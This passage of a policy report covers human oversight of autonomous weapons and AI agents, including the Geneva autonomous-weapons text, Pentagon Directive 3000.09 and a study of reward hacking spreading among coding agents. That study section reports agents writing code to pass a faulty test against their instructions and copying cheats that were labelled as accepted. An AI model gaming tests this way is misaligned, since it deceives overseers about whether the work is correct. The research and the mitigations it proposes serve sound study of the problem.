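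Attention may be the harder problem. In *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, Trevithick (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned in December of "a massive cognitive load" that already overwhelms operators. Cropsey wants the controls to be as intuitive as a phone's. That is a good aim for giving orders, but an interface that hides complexity can also hide what the aircraft is about to do, as the 737 MAX cockpit did.

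So far the Air Force has mostly reported first demonstrations and published few measurements. It has shown that a pilot can give orders to an uncrewed jet and that the jet can carry them out. It has not published whether the pair fights better than a pilot alone or hits fewer wrong targets. The Air Force has already ordered both aircraft into production and wants at least 500 by 2032, so it may have to settle how pilots work with them after buying many of them.

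### Cheating that spreads between agents

A person supervising a group of software agents must also manage what the agents learn from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Agents in teams could also read a shared file of their teammates' earlier work, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected.

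Of the agents that saw only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted. A manager who tested 100 agents on honest examples might therefore expect about four to cheat, but more than 90 might do so after the automatic check accepted one cheat and every agent read it.

Catching cheats didn't fully prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to cheat. Warnings from an honest agent helped much more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat without a label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

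Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This happened on only one of the two problems. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the other, so how much cheating spreads depends a lot on the task.

Cheating also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so it would be unwise to assume that any company's models are immune.

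The study undermines the assumption that agents fail independently, which both fan-out and ordinary spot checks rely on. Checking one agent in ten works well if each makes its own occasional mistakes, but badly if a mistake can reach the whole group before the next check. A supervisor with limited attention should probably focus on what enters the shared record, since everything else builds on it. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before a system labels any work as accepted. A supervisor who finds a bad piece of accepted work should also recheck whatever other agents produced after reading it.

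All the tasks were programming problems with a broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The result doesn't apply directly to drone swarms, where most machines exchange positions and targets instead of reading each other's work. It could apply to language-model agents that help prepare target lists, if they can see which earlier recommendations commanders approved.

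### What nobody has measured

The biggest gap is a proper test of a military team. The Air Force could have the same pilots fly the same simulated missions alone, with uncrewed wingmen, and with extra human wingmen, and could also have the uncrewed aircraft fly them without a pilot in charge. It should count wrong targets as well as victories, and record whether pilots rely on the wingmen more when the wingmen are right. Without the missions flown by uncrewed aircraft alone, the test could not show whether the team does better than the aircraft would by themselves, the same flaw as when a hospital compares its doctors only with themselves.

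Robotaxi companies already have data that would show how much their cars depend on people. A regulator could require them to report the number of requests for help per 1,000 miles, how long each took, how often staff gave a wrong answer and how often the car rejected it. Those figures would also help armies use real work to estimate fan-out (the number of machines one person can manage).

Another gap in the research is how human-AI teams change over time. Most experiments last less than a day, while pilots and their human wingmen train together for months. Over months, people might learn how a machine behaves and where it fails, or they might stop checking it. Software updates make this harder to study, because each one can change the machine's behavior just after a person has learned to work with it. Nobody knows how much retraining a pilot needs after an update, or whether the pilot would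 notice that an autonomous wingman behaves differently.

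## Which rules exist, and can they hold?

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside piloted jets before it has published how well pilots work with them, and no treaty on autonomous weapons limits what it may buy. General humanitarian law, a Pentagon directive and any limits that suppliers write into their contracts do apply. In September 2026, governments in Geneva agreed on a nonbinding text about these weapons. Civilian systems face tighter rules, which regulators can enforce.

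### The text agreed in Geneva

The agreed text grew out of a draft that the chair of the Geneva talks revised over two and a half years. The December 2025 version by the GGE on LAWS has five parts. The first defines the weapons, and the second restates general principles, including that humanitarian law imposes duties on states and people, "not on machines". The other three contain the rules.

**Prohibitions.** Nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. Nobody may use one if they can't anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. States should not make, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons that break these rules, except a few for training and developing countermeasures. Most of this already follows from general weapons law.

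**Human judgement and control.** A responsible chain of command must operate the weapon, and a person must assess whether an attack is legal. States should limit the types of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, for example by learning during the operation. People should be able to switch it off in time, or it should disable itself. It should stay within a set perimeter and attack only military objects.

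States should review the legality of a new weapon and repeat the review after any change that significantly affects how the weapon finds and attacks targets. They should also test it in realistic simulations, train its users, and take measures against biased data and automation bias.

States must hold individuals accountable and investigate possible violations through "effective internal mechanisms". They should also provide understandable screens, clear instructions and training. The weakness is that internal mechanisms leave each army to investigate itself, as the Pentagon has done over the school in Minab.

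The group adopted its final version on 4 September 2026 after a last round of cuts. The main differences are:

| | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Law that human control must serve | International law, in particular humanitarian law | The law that applies in armed conflict |
| Name for the human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
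| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | No reference |
| Limits on an operation | Types of target, time, area and number of attacks | Types of target, time and area |
| Switching the weapon off | In a timely manner | As far as feasible |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must" conduct them |

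Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It also reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability that were in drafts from earlier in 2026. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a Japanese news site, the ICRC complained that a ban on unpredictable weapons was left out of the final text despite broad support.

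Dropping design and development matters most to people who want control through design and command. A commander can limit where a weapon searches but can't correct the data that engineers trained it on. Losing traceability will also make accountability harder, since investigators can't find the decision behind a wrongful strike if nobody recorded it.

The stronger verb on legal reviews, "must", may change little. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record shortly before the adoption that it reads "must" as describing only duties a state already has. Turkey hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires these reviews.

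### The argument over "human control"

Governments argued at length about changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one of the last sessions, records their reasons. Israel objected that the old wording, read as a single idea, suggests that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. It said people can also exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain supported the change because it thinks human mechanisms are only one part of the control an army needs.

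Bonnie Docherty's statement to the same meeting for Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked governments to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Otherwise, a government could argue that it is enough for one piece of software to control another.

Singapore opposed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout the operation, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. The ICRC doesn't ask for constant control either. It told the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This position is closer to control through design and command than the public debate suggests.

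The ICRC and Canada disagreed more sharply about whether the measures are compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum for every autonomous weapon, although the details can vary. Canada said that they depend on the context and are not all required together. Suppose an army uses a drone that searches only a small area but has no off switch, although one would have been easy to fit. Limiting the area might be enough under Canada's reading, but the ICRC's would also require the switch.

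### The November 2026 review conference

The September text went to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. It ended early on 21 November after a night of negotiations, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The conference endorsed the text and had to decide what the expert group should do next. Nihon Jiji Shimbun compares the proposals with the result:

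| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| A proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

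The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changes, and could apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states replied that governments should settle the remaining questions while negotiating instead of discussing them all again. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law covers these weapons, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

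The conference gave the group two years to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature" and recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both assessments are reasonable. The group's previous mandate was only to list elements of an instrument, and it must now write the instrument. But it still decides by consensus, so any of the 128 parties could block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028. The parties couldn't even agree on an agenda or rules of procedure for the November conference.

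Support for a treaty is broad. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98. Jurist describes these as states "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, so some of the increase may come from a looser definition of support.

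The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but they aren't binding. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. In December 2024, 166 states had voted for an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, North Korea and Belarus had opposed it. That resolution was easier to support because it asked only for consultations, but the United States has clearly changed its vote.

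### The Pentagon's directive

The American military's rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and Sari cites the version of 25 January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, though people often think it requires such approval. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare, and the functions of a single weapon.

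It does require senior officials to review most new ones twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The reviewers include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they check:

- whether the design lets people exercise appropriate judgement
- whether the weapon completes its attacks within the intended time and area, and otherwise stops or asks an operator
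- whether it has safeguards against failure and tampering
- whether testing covers realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts
- whether lawyers have reviewed it

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, don't need this senior review. Neither do supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks. Supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, as are systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers. All of these still have to meet the directive's testing requirements. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military needs. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

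Exempting defensive weapons from senior review makes sense because they have to act quickly, but the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were also supervised and defending against missiles. Senior reviewers might have asked why the batteries' criteria for recognising missiles were so broad.

The directive is department policy, so the defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that the 2025 National Security Strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, and that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed it with a plan to speed up military AI.

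The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. A single command could collect failure reports from every unit and spot a fault that each unit had seen only once. But it would have an interest in getting its weapons into service, so the review should stay with officials outside it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In his January 2026 plan, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude model the military was already using, refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

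Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second limit in a statement on 26 February. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that using the models this way would endanger American troops and civilians. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. Amodei did not object to the weapons in principle and said they might prove critical for national defence.

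The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. In its view, the law and its own policies already set the limits, and elected officials and commanders are accountable for following them. A supplier with a veto might also withdraw a tool that troops depended on.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage American systems. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military used Claude alongside Maven during the war.

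Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law, partly because it was reluctant to interfere with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. Both rulings apply only while the litigation continues, and neither decided whether fully autonomous weapons are acceptable.

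A supplier has good reasons to limit how its product is used. It may know more than the buyer about how the product fails, and the buyer can go elsewhere. An engine maker that thought its engine would fail above a certain altitude would be right to say so in the contract. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was mostly of this kind, because it was based on concerns about reliability.

But a company's limits are a poor way to decide what an army may do. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a company that forbids autonomous weapons can later permit them, perhaps because it needs the money. The limits also work only until another supplier accepts the contract. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The published wording bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human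 control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so this clause forbids less than it seems to.

Ideally, suppliers would state what their models can't do reliably, and lawmakers would decide what follows from that. Until such a law exists, a supplier's refusal at least forces the government to argue for its position in public. Punishing the refusal could discourage other companies from reporting weaknesses in their products.

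### Civilian rules

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rule on human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
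- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

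The list reads like a summary of research on supervision. Its weakness is that people who are "aware" of automation bias still miss errors, as Skitka and colleagues found. A stronger rule would require companies to measure how many of the system's mistakes the overseers catch.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could use target-recognition software with less oversight than the Act will require of a company that uses AI to sort job applications.

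Cars mostly fall under separate rules. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, lets a car drive itself on motorways while the driver looks away. The maximum speed was at first 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h. The car must check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to do so, the car waits at least ten seconds in normal conditions and then comes to a safe stop. It must also record when the automated system was on and when it asked the driver to take over.

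The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an amendment has treated an automated system as meeting this requirement if it complies with the technical rules and with the law of the country where it operates. In January 2026, a UN expert group approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general. It would require manufacturers to present evidence that their cars are safe, let auditors inspect how they manage safety, and report problems once the cars are on the road.

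In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards instead of seeking approval first, and the regulator investigates afterwards, as it has with Waymo's cars around school buses. In either system, someone outside the company can demand data and order a recall. An army has no equivalent outside regulator, so a treaty would have to create one or work without one.

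### Checking compliance when autonomy is software

Arms control is easiest when inspectors can count things. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can watch an army destroy its tanks. Autonomy is much harder to verify, because an operator may be able to turn a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous weapon by changing its settings. The drone would look the same from outside, and an inspector who checked its software could not know whether someone changed it afterward.

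Letting inspectors read the code would also give away secrets. An inspector who learned how a weapon recognises tanks would know how to hide tanks from it. Turkey said at the Geneva talks that nothing in the September text should require states to share source code or training data, and other governments with arms industries would probably agree.

Wreckage provides some evidence of whether a drone chose its own target, as it did after the drone attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. But an onboard computer is only a reason for suspicion, because a drone that just finishes an attack on a target chosen by its pilot may carry a similar one.

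Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a more promising method in 2013. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, showing who ordered it and what that person saw. It would give an international body a digital fingerprint of the record. If someone later questioned the attack, the army would have to show the record to inspectors, who could check that it still matched the fingerprint.

Inspectors could also check records at random. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 drone attacks and breaks the rules in 50 of them. If the inspectors pick 60 records, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95^60).

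This works only if the army records every attack honestly. It could leave out the worst ones or make up an order before creating the fingerprint. Inspectors could compare the number of records with the number of munitions used and with reports from the places that were hit. That would make cheating harder, but few armies would let anyone count their munitions during a war.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to check than a limit on operating time or area. Checking the limit would require flight records, while breaches of the ban would leave more visible evidence, because repeated attacks on people by drones with no link to a pilot would be hard to explain. Governments could also test each other's exported weapons by jamming the control link and seeing whether the weapons choose a target.

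Weak verification can ruin a treaty, but it doesn't always. The ban on biological weapons has had no inspectors since it came into force in 1975, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme while a member. The landmine treaty relies mainly on governments' own reports, yet most members have destroyed their stockpiles. Mines were less valuable to those armies, and the people they injure are visible evidence of continued use. Autonomous weapons would also leave visible injuries, but armies may find them far more useful than mines.

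### A treaty without the major powers

If the CCW stays deadlocked, supporters could negotiate elsewhere. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for this after the November conference. Amnesty International UK had already compared the deadlock to the conditions that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions when the previous review conference failed in 2021. In the 1990s the CCW could agree only on limits for landmines, so Canada and other governments negotiated a full ban outside it within about a year.

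The landmine treaty changed what the United States, Russia and China did, even though they never joined it. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and the United States stopped using them almost entirely for decades. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly stop its members from making or exporting them, and could make banks and component makers reluctant to do business with those who do. It would also settle what the rules are, which may matter to an American commander fighting beside allies who have joined.

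But the landmine treaty has held up worst where its members feel most threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left it since late 2025 because they fear Russia, which never joined. Ukraine has said it is suspending the treaty while the war lasts. These governments had kept to the treaty for years, until they thought mines might help to stop an invasion.

The pressure would probably be greater with autonomous weapons. An army can replace mines with other obstacles, artillery or more troops, but it may have no good substitute for a drone that works under jamming beyond the range of a fibre-optic cable. Nihon Jiji Shimbun argues that a treaty without North Korea, Russia and China would restrict Japan but not these neighbours. North Korea and Russia voted against negotiations, and China abstained. The Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* favours the CCW for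 a similar reason, since its parties include all the major military powers.

A narrow treaty would have a better chance of lasting. Under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a threatened country could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, radars and missiles. It would give up less, and violations would be easier to recognise. The ICRC's condition that no civilians or civilian objects be nearby would be much harder to keep in a war fought in towns. If one treaty included both rules, a government that couldn't accept the condition might reject the ban as well.

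### What voluntary norms have achieved

Governments have also made commitments that are not legally binding. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for legal reviews, testing, trained users, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. A separate series of summits, REAIM, began in The Hague the same year and has produced similar principles. In 2025 a commission advising REAIM recommended that AI should never be able to authorise a nuclear strike, according to CIGI.

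These efforts have given officials a shared vocabulary, much of which reappears in the September text. They may help a defence ministry without a policy to write one. There is little evidence that they have stopped anyone from building or using a particular weapon, and they include no way to check whether they have.

They have also lost support. At the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration. The United States and China declined, and Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that this made other countries more hesitant. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government would be better off if all showed restraint but fears being the only one that does.

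A non-binding document of the kind the United States wants from Geneva would have the same problem. It could still be useful if governments agreed to publish their review procedures, report accidents and warn each other about patrols by armed drones. Rivals could see whether a government was taking these steps, and none of them would require it to give up a weapon.
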